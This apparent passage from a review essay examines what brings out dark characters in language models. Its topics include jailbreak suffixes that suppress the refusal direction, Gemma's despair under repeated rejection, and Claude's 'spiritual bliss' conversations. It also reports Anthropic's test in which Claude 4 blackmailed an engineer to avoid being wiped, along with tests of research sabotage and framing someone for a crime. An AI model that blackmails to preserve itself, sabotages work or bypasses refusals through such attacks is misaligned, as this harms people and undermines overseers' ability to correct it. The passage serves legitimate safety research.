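| Position on the Assistant Axis | Stays fairly close to normal | Moves away from the Assistant |
| "Evil" direction or toxic persona feature | No higher than in other harmful answers | Higher than in other harmful answers |
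| Reply when the string follows a harmless request | Helpful or garbled | Cruel or menacing |

Both explanations predict a drop in the refusal signal, so that drop can't be used to distinguish them. A result could also match neither column fully. If the model moved far from the Assistant while its measures of evil stayed low, the string would have brought out a different character that was compliant but not hostile.

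### What the strings do to refusal

Most of the evidence from inside the models concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identifies a direction in the activity of chat models that largely controls whether they refuse. Removing this direction made the models answer many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. In preliminary tests, removing the direction did not change the models' personality or their behaviour outside refusal, so a model can start complying with harmful requests without becoming a different character.

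The same paper reports a test of one optimised string on Qwen 1.8B, a very small chat model. The model was given 128 harmful requests, each on its own, with the optimised string, and with a random string of the same length. The refusal signal was strong for the plain requests and for those with random strings, but with the optimised string it fell to about the level of harmless requests. Both kinds of string were unfamiliar text, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the fall. The test covered only one optimised string and one model.

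Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether strings found for one harmful request also worked on others. Their study was much larger, with 10,000 strings for each of four chat models. Success depended mainly on how far the string pushed the model's activity away from refusal. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less, and its importance varied between models.

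A change of character should show up at least partly in that sideways movement, so this result favours a narrower effect on refusal. But Ball and colleagues measured the size of the movement, not which characters it led towards, so it could include a modest shift towards a hostile character.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that in Gemma 2 2B the strings act mainly through the chat markers just before the reply. When the researchers stopped information from the string reaching those markers, almost all of the previously successful attacks failed. With the string in place, the harmful request had very little influence on the last marker. This fits the idea of a fault, because the activity that shapes the start of the reply carries little information about the request's harmfulness.

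Results from Ben-Tov and colleagues also suggest that the string does more than produce a compliant opening. When they wrote such an opening into the reply themselves, harmful answers were more common with the string than with meaningless filler. Blocking the string's influence on the markers still defeated most of these attacks.

So the string must do more than produce the word "Sure", though its further effect need not be a change of character. At the markers, the model combines the information it uses to begin its reply, and the markers also signal that the Assistant speaks next. Interference there could disrupt the Assistant's refusal, its character or both.

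### Recognising harm and being hostile

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it, which might seem malicious. Activity at the end of the user's request reflected whether the request was harmful, while activity at the end of the whole prompt reflected whether the model would refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong.

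They asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and the answers showed that the harm and refusal signals differ. Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at no, even though the same change made the models refuse such requests.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked the harm and refusal signals into the replies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B under several kinds of jailbreak. A DAN-style role-play prompt weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong. Rewording the request to seem innocent weakened the harm signal while the refusal signal was active. In both cases, the harm signal was strong once the models were writing their harmful answers.

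This happened even when the attack was only a rewording, so a strong harm signal may just reflect the content of the text the model is writing and is not a reliable sign of a hostile character. Chua and colleagues left out optimised strings on the grounds that earlier work had already analysed them.

A more direct test would use the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which identified the feature, measured its response to 15,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet and 15,000 harmless prompts. The feature was stronger in a random persona jailbreak than in a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and stronger than in a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. When the researchers activated the feature artificially, the model answered like a comic villain, asking for unlimited control over everyone's lives when offered a single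 wish.

This test separated jailbreaks that describe a transgressive character from those that don't, but it did not examine optimised strings separately. If such a string strongly activated the feature, that would support a change of character, unless the harmful answer alone caused the activation. One control would be to remove the refusal direction, have the model answer the same request without the string, and compare the feature's strength in the two answers.

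The Assistant Axis could provide a second test. Lu and colleagues found that role-play jailbreaks push models away from the Assistant, but the studies of optimised strings described above predate this work and did not use the axis. The evidence clearly shows that these strings suppress refusal, but it does not yet show how they affect the model's character.

### Unreadable prompts with ordinary meanings

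The same kind of search can also find nonsense that works like a harmless request. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) started with 100 ordinary instructions, including one to describe how stars form. For each, they looked for a garbled prompt that would make Vicuna's replies as similar as possible to its replies to the original. They called these prompts "evil twins", using "evil" to mean only that people can't read them.

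The researchers had GPT-4 read 100 of Vicuna's replies and guess the instruction behind them. In over 90% of cases, the best garbled prompts reproduced the original instruction's effect more closely than GPT-4's readable guesses did. This is partly because the search optimised the same measure that the researchers used for the comparison. But the prompts also worked on other models. When GPT-4 judged how well the replies answered the original instruction, it gave the top rating to 75% of Gemini Pro's replies and 62% of its own, but only 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's.

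Other researchers found similar results with longer material. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that models could answer questions about passages that looked like noise to people, with 82% of their normal accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on another. Models can therefore answer normally even when the form of the text is very unfamiliar.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied why such prompts work. They analysed 208 in Pythia-6.9B, a base model, and repeated the main experiments in other models. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output. Other tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. The rest included keywords loosely related to the output, and the last token usually led naturally into it. One prompt that produced a line from a film review contained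 the word "critics" and ended with an opening quotation mark.

Similarly, Cherepanova and Zou noticed that their prompts that led to Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or part of "Wikipedia", although the sentences never did. The fragment seems to have acted as a clue to the kind of document, as the persona selection model would predict for readable text.

Optimised strings may not work purely through faults. If a fragment such as "wiki" can suggest an encyclopedia, a fragment of an insult could suggest an angry speaker, and the character would then come from the readable text rather than the nonsense. But the prompts are far more fragile than ordinary clues would be. In Cherepanova and Zou's tests, removing or replacing a single token made over 70% of the successful prompts fail, and removing the punctuation disrupted 97%. The test required the model to produce the exact target sentence,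 so some of the failed outputs may still have had the right topic or voice. Optimised strings may well combine readable clues with faults, in proportions that vary from string to string.

### Why a catalogue of attacks cannot give a rate

Attackers, and researchers who test models' defences, search for strings that produce harmful outputs. Hardly anyone has a reason to search for a string that makes a chatbot unusually kind. The known strings will therefore be mostly harmful, even if nonsense has no tendency to produce hostile characters.

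In Cherepanova and Zou's results, the proportion of successes that were harmful depended heavily on the choice of targets. In LLaMA2-7B, the search succeeded for 110 of 200 harmful sentences and 178 of 600 harmless ones, so harmful text made up 38% of the successes. If half of the 800 targets had been harmful, that share would have been about 65% with the same model and the same success rates.

The existence of a harmful string also doesn't show how common such strings are. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens. A successful search shows that at least one of them produces the chosen text, but gives almost no evidence about the rest. Likewise, Melamed and colleagues set out to reproduce harmless instructions with evil twins, so their success doesn't show that nonsense is naturally benign.

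Failed searches are less affected by this problem, because nobody chose what the model would write instead. Searches on LLaMA2-7B failed for 422 of the 600 harmless targets. Cherepanova and Zou print four failures among their main examples, two from this model and two from Vicuna-7B, and all four are mild. One reply described a pop album but named the wrong band, and another began a web page about the best cleaning services. A third called the prompt a cryptic message and offered to interpret it, and the last treated the prompt as the code of an email. Cherepanova and Zou add that models given completely random tokens typically replied that the question didn't make sense.

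Four examples are too few to give a rate. Scoring all 422 failures for hostility and despair would give a better estimate of how nonsense affects the model than any collection of successful attacks, although even a failed search moves the model some way towards its target.

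## Repeated failure and open-ended talk: despair in some models, bliss in others

Some of Google's models express despair when users reject every answer. When two copies of a Claude model talk to each other without a task, the conversation tends to end in expressions of gratitude and spiritual bliss. Both situations are unusual, so if unfamiliarity itself made models dark, the Claude conversations should end badly too.

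### Impossible puzzles and repeated rejection

Soligo and colleagues gave tasks to nine models from seven families and then rejected their answers. They collected 4,000 replies from each model, half in three-turn conversations about unsolvable number puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without reaching 150 along the way, and was falsely told that a solution existed. In other conversations the user rejected answers to questions as easy as the capital of France, made aggressive or sarcastic remarks, objected seven times in a row, or began with a request from a public collection of real chats.

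Google's open model Gemma 3 27B produced the most frustrated responses. Its mean score on the 0-to-10 frustration scale rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Over 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored at least 5, which the researchers count as high negative emotion, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. In a response that scored 6, Gemma wrote that it was "clearly failing spectacularly at this problem". A response that scored 10 contained broken sentences and a row of crying emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote harsh self-criticism, in one case about its "frankly astounding inability" to solve the puzzle, but its sentences stayed coherent. Claude's responses contained little stronger than "ugh".

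The distress was mostly directed inwards. In a separate test, a Claude model played users who tried to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration. Gemma expressed more fear, depression and frustration than the other models, but not more anger. This despair has little in common with the threats in the Bing transcripts. Gemini Flash came closer to defiance when it said it would not respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

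Gemma was still addressing the user and working on the puzzle when it broke down, which suggests that the Assistant itself had turned dark. If so, the breakdown was neither a loss of the Assistant nor a shift among the other characters. Soligo and colleagues suggest that internal measures such as the Assistant Axis could show what changes from turn to turn.

### Unfamiliar or just unpleasant

Constant rejection is both unusual and unpleasant, and Soligo and colleagues ran controls that help separate the two. In one, the user replied "Continue", "Okay" or "Go on" instead of objecting. Frustration then stayed flat, at about 1.7 for the puzzles and 0.2 for the requests from real chats. A user who says "Go on" after every failed attempt is at least as unusual as one who complains, so this is good evidence that the criticism mattered more than the unusualness.

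Another control put the whole history into a single user message that quoted the model's earlier answers. This layout is unusual for a chat, but it made little difference, and 77% of the puzzle replies showed high frustration by the eighth turn.

Pretraining text may explain why criticism has this effect. People who are repeatedly told they are wrong often get upset, so a string of rejections is evidence that the next speaker will be upset. On this reading, the rejections describe the character, though less directly than the Copilot prompt described a tyrant.

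Seeing its own earlier replies seems to add to the model's frustration. When the researchers replaced those replies with a note that they had been omitted, about 14% of puzzle replies were highly frustrated by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the model could see them. This may be because, as in the Waluigi argument, one distressed line is strong evidence of a distressed speaker. However, the omitted replies also contained the failed attempts, so the model had less evidence that it had failed. Replacing them with calm versions of the same failures would show whether the distressed wording or the evidence of failure matters.

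### Base models compared with their post-trained versions

Base models don't reliably play the Assistant in a chat, so Soligo and colleagues had each model continue a partly written reply. They took 20 of Gemma's highly frustrated replies, ten about puzzles and ten about text questions, and cut them off where emotional language first appeared. They also cut the puzzle replies after 20 tokens, while the tone was still neutral. A Claude model reworded these openings to remove Gemma's style. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, then wrote 50 continuations of each opening.

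The three base models behaved similarly. On the puzzles, none had a mean frustration score above 1.5. On the text questions, where the openings were already emotional, 14% of OLMo's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. From a neutral opening, 6% of post-trained Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2% of base Gemma's and none of post-trained Qwen's or OLMo's.

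The figures for neutral openings come from only ten prompts, so one or two of them could account for much of the gap between 2% and 6%. But the direction was the same across the settings, and the finished models differ by a very large margin in full conversations.

These results count against the claim that pretraining text alone decides how dark a model becomes under strain. All three base models sometimes continued a frustrated reply with more frustration, a tendency that must come from pretraining. Post-training then changed how often this happened, in opposite directions for different models. OLMo's base version was the most prone to frustration on the text questions, yet its finished version stayed calm. Soligo and colleagues could not identify which part of Gemma's post-training was responsible, because they had no access to the details of that training or to intermediate versions of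 the model.

Post-training made another model's view of the world bleaker. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave models an 18-item psychological survey about what the world is like. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B answered within the human range on whether the world is good, safe and alive. Its post-trained version scored below that range on all three. The researchers suggest that learning to anticipate harm in users' requests may make a model describe the world as more dangerous. However, they had only one such pair, and a cautious Assistant could call the world unsafe without being hostile or despairing.

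If post-training can make a model's responses darker, a chatbot may seem darker than its base model even before anyone gives it a strange input. Comparing the two therefore doesn't always show whether strange inputs brought out a dark character.

### Training the despair out

Soligo and colleagues also found that a small amount of further training could remove most of Gemma's distress. They paired 280 frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles, then used direct preference optimisation to make the calm replies more likely and the frustrated ones less likely. Across all the tests, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to text questions, although the training had used only number puzzles. The model's scores on mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

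Two other remedies worked less well. Reassuring Gemma in the prompt more than halved its mean frustration in three-turn conversations, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Training it to imitate 650 calm replies did not help, and using replies in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher made the problem slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the resulting longer replies left more room for emotional language.

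The successful training prevented distress but did not teach Gemma to recover from it. When the retrained model continued a reply that already expressed extreme frustration, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5, about the same as for the base model. None of the models in this test recovered consistently. According to the Waluigi argument, a dark state should be hard to leave, and this result supports that, at least for despair and within a single reply.

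Some evidence suggests that the training changed more than Gemma's vocabulary. The researchers tracked how strongly the model's middle layers favoured words for different emotions. In ordinary Gemma, anger was already high early in a frustrated conversation, and sadness replaced it by the end. Both were much weaker when the retrained model processed the same text. Retraining only the last 20 layers had little effect on expressed distress, which also suggests that the distress had a cause beyond word choice. But the middle-layer measure relies on emotional vocabulary, so it could miss a state that does not make such words more likely.

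### Distress in other models and in real use

In the Gemma tests, researchers deliberately tried to frustrate the model, which most users don't do. Anthropic looked at real use in its 2025 system card for Claude 4, the technical report it published with those models. An automatic screen of 250,000 conversations from early testing of Claude Opus 4 found some sign of distress in 0.55% and signs of extreme happiness or joy in 0.71%. The most common causes of distress were repeated requests for harmful or graphic content. Another cause was technical failure, often combined with growing frustration from the user. Questions about the model's identity and consciousness were among the causes of both distress and happiness.

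More recent reports describe a rarer problem in which the model's own reasoning seems to provoke the outburst. Soligo and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports signs of distress in the text and inside the model in specific cases of conflicted reasoning. They also cite a November 2025 Google report in which Gemini 3 Pro used a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated.

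*Overview*, part of a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a related failure called "answer thrashing". During training, the model writes a different word from the intended one, then gets stuck in a loop trying to correct it. The reaction resembles Gemma's in that it follows repeated failure, but each wrong word counts as a failure even if no user criticises it. The task may also be ordinary, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation. The cause may be a conflict between what training has made likely and what the model has just worked out.

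### Two Claudes with nothing to do

A model talking to a copy of itself is also in an unusual position, because post-training mostly prepares it to answer people who want something. For the 2025 system card, Anthropic ran 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns between two instances of Claude Opus 4. In 90–100% of them, the pair soon turned to philosophical questions about consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and later wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. Many conversations ended in Sanskrit terms, emojis or empty space representing silence. The word "love" appeared in 95% of transcripts, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

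Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to reach from different starting points, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90% figure to the whole progression, but that figure covers only the shift to philosophy. Anthropic reports that "most" conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity by turn 30.

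Claude also reached spiritual bliss in tests of whether it would misbehave, some of which gave it harmful tasks. About 13% of these conversations got there within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network, including cryptocurrency laundering, and ended in Zen phrases about a gateless gate. But when the two Claudes could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually with warm thanks and before the spiritual stage. The more extreme endings therefore depended partly on the experiment keeping the models talking after they would otherwise have stopped.

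### Why bliss, and why not something darker

Anthropic's researchers don't know the cause. Bowman and Fish, in *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, discuss an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander: Claude has a slight leaning towards warmth, and each copy reflects it back a little more strongly. In the simplest version, if every message is g times as warm as the one before, then

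warmth of message n = warmth of message 1 × g^(n−1)

With g at 1.1, the sixtieth message would be about 277 times as warm as the first, while at 0.9 the warmth would soon vanish. The same process could amplify frustration in a model that tends towards it, so a feedback loop can explain why a mood becomes extreme, but not which mood it will be.

Bowman thinks the explanation is about right, but Fish is surprised that this one tendency so consistently outgrows all the others. The simple loop also does not predict the conversations' changes in direction. They move from talk about consciousness to manic joy, then to calm and near-silence, whereas a loop should produce ever deeper philosophy or ever wilder joy.

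Bowman had also tried to produce something darker. Before these experiments, people had published conversations between Claude models under the name "infinite backrooms", often with prophecies about the end of the world in the style of a computer terminal. Bowman wrote similar prompts and got almost none of this, but bliss kept appearing. The prompts were not the ones used online, so the darker style may need a particular wording. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general pull towards dark characters, because Bowman was trying to elicit one.

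The neuropsychiatrist Pollak, in *All the demons hiding in your AIs… ranked!*, argues that the bliss state occurs too reliably to be explained by the small amount of spiritual text of this kind in typical training data. That would also count against the idea that the model simply returns to average pretraining text. But other models could also become mystical when Lu and colleagues steered them strongly away from the Assistant. Measuring Claude's position on the Assistant Axis during conversations that reach the bliss state would show whether it has moved away from the Assistant or become an exaggerated version of it.

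### Where other models settle

In later experiments, how conversations ended depended on the model. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran five conversations of 60 messages for each of seven models. A judge model had to assign each stretch of conversation to one of six phases, the last two of which were spiritual convergence and compressed symbolic language. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the blissful stages in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Because the scale had no phase for dark endings, it was poorly suited to detecting them.

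The researchers then asked the models harmful questions after the finished conversations. Every model that had room to improve gave safer answers than before, with the largest gains after blissful conversations. Entering something like a strange state of mind therefore does not always make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. But the blissful conversations came mostly from different models than the others did, and in DeepSeek a conversation about arithmetic also made attacks less successful. The spiritual content may therefore have contributed little to the safer answers.

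Ko and Geiping studied 20-turn debates on controversial topics, comparing replies with a program that turns text into numerical summaries of meaning. When models debated copies of themselves, the replies of different models started out similar and then separated, with each model's replies forming their own region. The same happened when both copies had the neutral role of discussant. When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku tended to draw its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The regions reflect style and content, not mood, but they give no sign of a common character behind every Assistant.

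*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) points to more similarity between model families. Prompts that kept GPT, Claude and Gemini models focused on their own processing led all three to describe subjective experiences, in more similar terms than they used under the control prompts. They may have agreed more because a prompt about the self suggests a particular reply much more strongly than an open-ended greeting does.

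Anthropic's own models have changed too. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, another page of the notes on the Mythos Preview card, the most common topic in Claude Sonnet 4's conversations with itself was consciousness, at about 72%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity, at about 46%. *Section 7* of the notes reports that uncertainty was the most common topic for Mythos Preview, at 50%, and that 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself. The setup was equally open-ended for every model, so the change must come from the models. Since they differ in both pretraining and post-training, the comparison doesn't show which stage caused it.

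### Chatbots as therapy clients

The darkest stories in this group come from *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025), which addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients and asked about their early years, conflicts, relationships and fears. A news report by Dolan, *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, brought the study wider notice in September 2026.

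Gemini described pretraining as waking up among a billion televisions, its human raters as strict parents, and safety testing as gaslighting. It added, "I would rather be useless than be wrong". Grok mentioned "invisible walls", and ChatGPT described shame at its mistakes. Claude repeatedly declined the role and said it had no feelings.

The therapist promised the models that they would be "safe, supported and heard", and the questions came from a list for human clients, who usually seek therapy because something is wrong. No prompt told the models that they were traumatised, but some questions suggested themes for the answers. The models talked most about training, judgement and shame when asked how they related to the people who evaluate or rely on them.

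A later version of the study, from July 2026, tested how much the setting mattered. In 100 of its 525 sessions, the researchers varied the interviewer's manner and then gave the models a standard anxiety questionnaire, one item at a time. In humans, a score of 10 or more out of 21 counts as moderate or severe anxiety.

| Interviewer's manner | Mean anxiety score | Sessions with moderate or severe scores |
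|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapist who reframes each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declines to discuss feelings | 0 | 0% |

The models named the questionnaire correctly in every session, so the difference does not depend on whether they recognised it. Format could matter just as much. In earlier sessions, one version of ChatGPT reached the maximum on a worry scale when it received the items one at a time, but scored near the minimum when it received the whole questionnaire at once. A neutral interview about a chatbot's inner life is also an unusual request, but it produced almost no anxiety. The anxious character therefore seems to have come from the warm, therapeutic framing rather than from the unfamiliar situation.

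Khadangi and colleagues argue that the stories nevertheless have a stable core. The same themes appeared when each question started a new chat, and when the setting was a performance review instead of therapy. When the models had to describe themselves in the third person without emotion, the 175 answers no longer mentioned shame, but 60% still mentioned training. The researchers infer that the models have a lasting pattern of conflict between being useful, being judged and being constrained, which the models express in emotional language in the therapy setting.

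The experiments support the second part of that claim better than the first. An AI system that has to talk about its past, its limits and its evaluation has little to discuss except training and rules, so these themes would recur even without underlying conflict. A fairer test of a dark leaning would count only mentions of shame, fear and punishment, and compare them with mentions of pride, curiosity and gratitude in answers to equally open questions.

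The differences between models are harder to dismiss. Gemini gave the darkest account of its training, and the only closed models that Soligo and colleagues could reliably drive to despair were also Gemini models. The two studies used different versions of Gemini and very different prompts, so the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, a model's reaction to an odd conversation depends partly on a tendency that the model has in all such conversations.

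## Unfamiliar situations and the pull of stories about dangerous AI

Anthropic's blackmail test presents an unfamiliar situation in familiar wording. Claude works as an office agent with the stated goal of serving American interests. It reads in emails that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 treated this prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. That explanation works only if the pretraining text contains enough such stories to create the expectation.

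### How much of the training text is fiction

Developers have trained language models on novels from the start. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) reports that the first GPT was trained on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels in popular genres such as romance and fantasy. Google's BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, was trained on the same novels and Wikipedia. Roland and So also cite Alex Reisner's count in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of some 170,000 books in the training set for LLaMA, released by Meta in 2023, were fiction.

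Roland and So describe this as a massive preponderance of fiction, but books made up only 4.5% of LLaMA's training mix, according to Touvron and colleagues, who built the model. If novels are about as long as other books, the fiction among those books was roughly 1.5% of the mix.

The web holds more fiction, along with plot summaries and arguments about films, but it is hard to establish how much. Recent training sets of trillions of tokens come almost entirely from web crawls, with no summary of their contents (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025, *Organize the Web*). Wettig and colleagues built programs that sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. They found that the filters developers use to select high-quality pages change the mix of topics and formats, so two models' training sets could contain quite different amounts of fiction even if they came from the same crawl.

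Fiction can matter even when it makes up a small share of the training data. Roland and So compared a BERT model trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and novels, and concluded that the novels significantly affected how the model generates characters.

The best figure for how much pretraining text is about AI comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The paper used a blocklist to find documents that discuss AI or mention intelligent nonhumans, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000, in a negative way. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The share that portrays a dangerous AI must be smaller, because the list also caught documents such as product news and research papers.

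### Cheerful language and sinister machines

Human language as a whole leans positive. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds and colleagues (2015) had native speakers of ten languages rate about 100,000 common words on a scale from sad to happy. The words came from 24 text collections, including books, news, song lyrics, film subtitles and tweets. In every collection, the typical word was rated happier than neutral.

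A model could still expect one particular kind of character to behave badly. Suppose a training set has 100,000 passages in which a character makes a choice, and the character behaves badly in 5,000 of them, or 5%. In 100 of the 100,000 passages, the character is an AI that someone is about to shut down, and it behaves badly in 70 of those. A model that has learned this pattern would expect a threatened AI to behave badly 70% of the time. Deleting all 100 passages would only lower the overall rate to 4.9%, so the overall rate barely depends on how threatened AIs behave.

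The positivity finding is more relevant to the idea that strange input makes a model fall back on an average of its training text. If the model averaged over all of that text, its output should be mildly cheerful. The blackmail prompt, however, specifies the role in detail.

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found that they were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, although fear of losing control of it had been growing. Fiction may well be darker than this coverage. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, argues that most of our common myths about AI are bad news, citing the *Terminator* films, *2001*, *Ex Machina* and *The Matrix*.

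Those are famous examples, not a count, and popular fiction has friendly robots too. For the blackmail test, the relevant measure is how often a fictional AI that faces shutdown, and has power over the person responsible, uses that power. Even an exact count of good and bad AIs would be the wrong measure, because it would include characters like R2-D2, who seldom face that choice.

The influence of such writing is easier to trace in an example from Marks and colleagues. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, ending with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock motive in depictions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. But their opening had already given the model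 a secret to hide, so the example shows where it got the details of a scheming AI and leaves open whether it would have schemed unprompted.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail largely to a gap left by safety training that didn't include tools. They also considered that the training meant to make Claude harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or that training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect.

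One of their tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, in a prompt that called the AI either Claude or one of several other names chosen at random. Misconduct was significantly more common under the other names, though still quite common under "Claude". This suggests that some of the safety training is tied to the character called Claude and carries over only partly to an AI with a different name.

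A new name weakens the Assistant character without describing a villain, so a rise in misconduct is what we would expect if the model lost that character. The rise isn't evidence of a pull towards hostile characters, because the scene was equally dramatic under every name. A researcher could test for such a pull by putting the renamed AIs in a dull scene with a small temptation, such as a chance to falsify a timesheet, and checking whether they still behaved worse than Claude.

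The case against the two rival explanations is weaker than it first appears. Kutasov and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning reduced misconduct, even in a model that had received none of their new training documents. If rewards had caused the blackmail, they reason, more reinforcement learning should not have helped. But those runs used only exercises aimed at harmlessness. They didn't test what happens when a model also practises many computer tasks that reward it for finishing the job, so the blackmail could still be a side effect of skills training.

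The blackmailing replies also don't read much like a villain's. In one published example, the model writes that its plan could be considered blackmail, describes this as "an ethical gray area", and goes ahead because its primary directive is to serve American interests. Threatening to expose an affair is menacing, so the conduct fits a negative-valence character. But the reasoning reads like that of a zealous official who has forgotten the limits of the job, and it shows no sign of malice towards Kyle.

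### Stories about well-behaved AIs

If the model learned its conduct from fiction, training on different fiction should change that conduct. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with 14 million tokens of machine-written stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. They trained a base model on the stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and compared it with a model trained only on the chats. The stories reduced misconduct in the tests, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar dilemmas.

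A larger collection combined stories with documents about the constitution, many of them in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories whose characters set healthy boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Many of these stories described nothing more dramatic than an awkward conversation with a user. Adding them reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the same training without them.

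These results are good evidence that text in the style of pretraining data affects what a model does in situations that its safety training barely covers. They are weaker evidence that stories about dangerous AIs caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

The stories may have helped by teaching values. Besides showing the AI behaving well, their narrators explained its decisions and described its inner state as it made them. A model could have learned from this which considerations should decide a hard case, regardless of how it expected AIs in general to behave. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which feature of the stories matters, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

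Some of their other results favour teaching values. Training on over 300 million tokens about the constitution, including some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. Models that recalled the constitution's contents more accurately also tended to do better on the blackmail test. An essay about Claude's principles tells the model what kind of character Claude is, even though it doesn't replace a fictional villain with a hero, and that could keep the model in the Assistant character when a scene turns dramatic.

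Three sets of stories could distinguish between these possibilities. In the first, an AI behaves well and the narrator explains why. In the second, the AI behaves equally well but the narrator doesn't explain why. The third applies the same explanations as the first to human characters and includes no AI. If the stories work by changing what the model expects of AIs, the second set should reduce blackmail and the third should have little effect. If they work by teaching values, the third set should reduce blackmail nearly as much as the first.

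### Good conduct with and without reasons

The same researchers had also tried training the model on dilemmas like those in the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could reach its goal unethically, and kept only those in which it did not. Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

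They then produced new replies to the same kind of dilemma, this time instructing the model to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty. They removed this instruction before training. The assistant behaved no better in these transcripts, since it had always resisted the temptation, but its replies contained much more reasoning about ethics. Training on the best version of this data reduced misconduct to about 3%.

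The comparison is useful because the AI's behaviour was the same in both sets. If misconduct came simply from an expectation that AIs in dramas misbehave, thousands of dramas in which the AI behaved well should have changed that expectation a lot. But they had only a modest effect until they also included the reasons for the AI's behaviour. This is consistent with the Bayesian account of characters, because a villain may also hold back, and explaining the principle behind the restraint is stronger evidence of good character. However, the account would not obviously have predicted the size of the difference.

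Training on advice to other people worked as well as training on either kind of drama. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma. In the printed example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval, and Claude weighs the question at length. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations achieved the same improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas with ethical reasoning, which had reduced misconduct to about 1%. The quality of the replies accounted for most of the improvement. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better, misconduct rose to 19%.

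These conversations contain no tools and no AI in danger, so they neither made the test situation familiar nor showed the model a different way for such a story to end. This makes the result the best evidence here for teaching values. It doesn't show that the stories are redundant, because the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The fall from 65% to 19% was on blackmail alone, while the fall from 22% to 3% was an average over three tests. Kutasov and colleagues also report that the benefits of the different methods add up.

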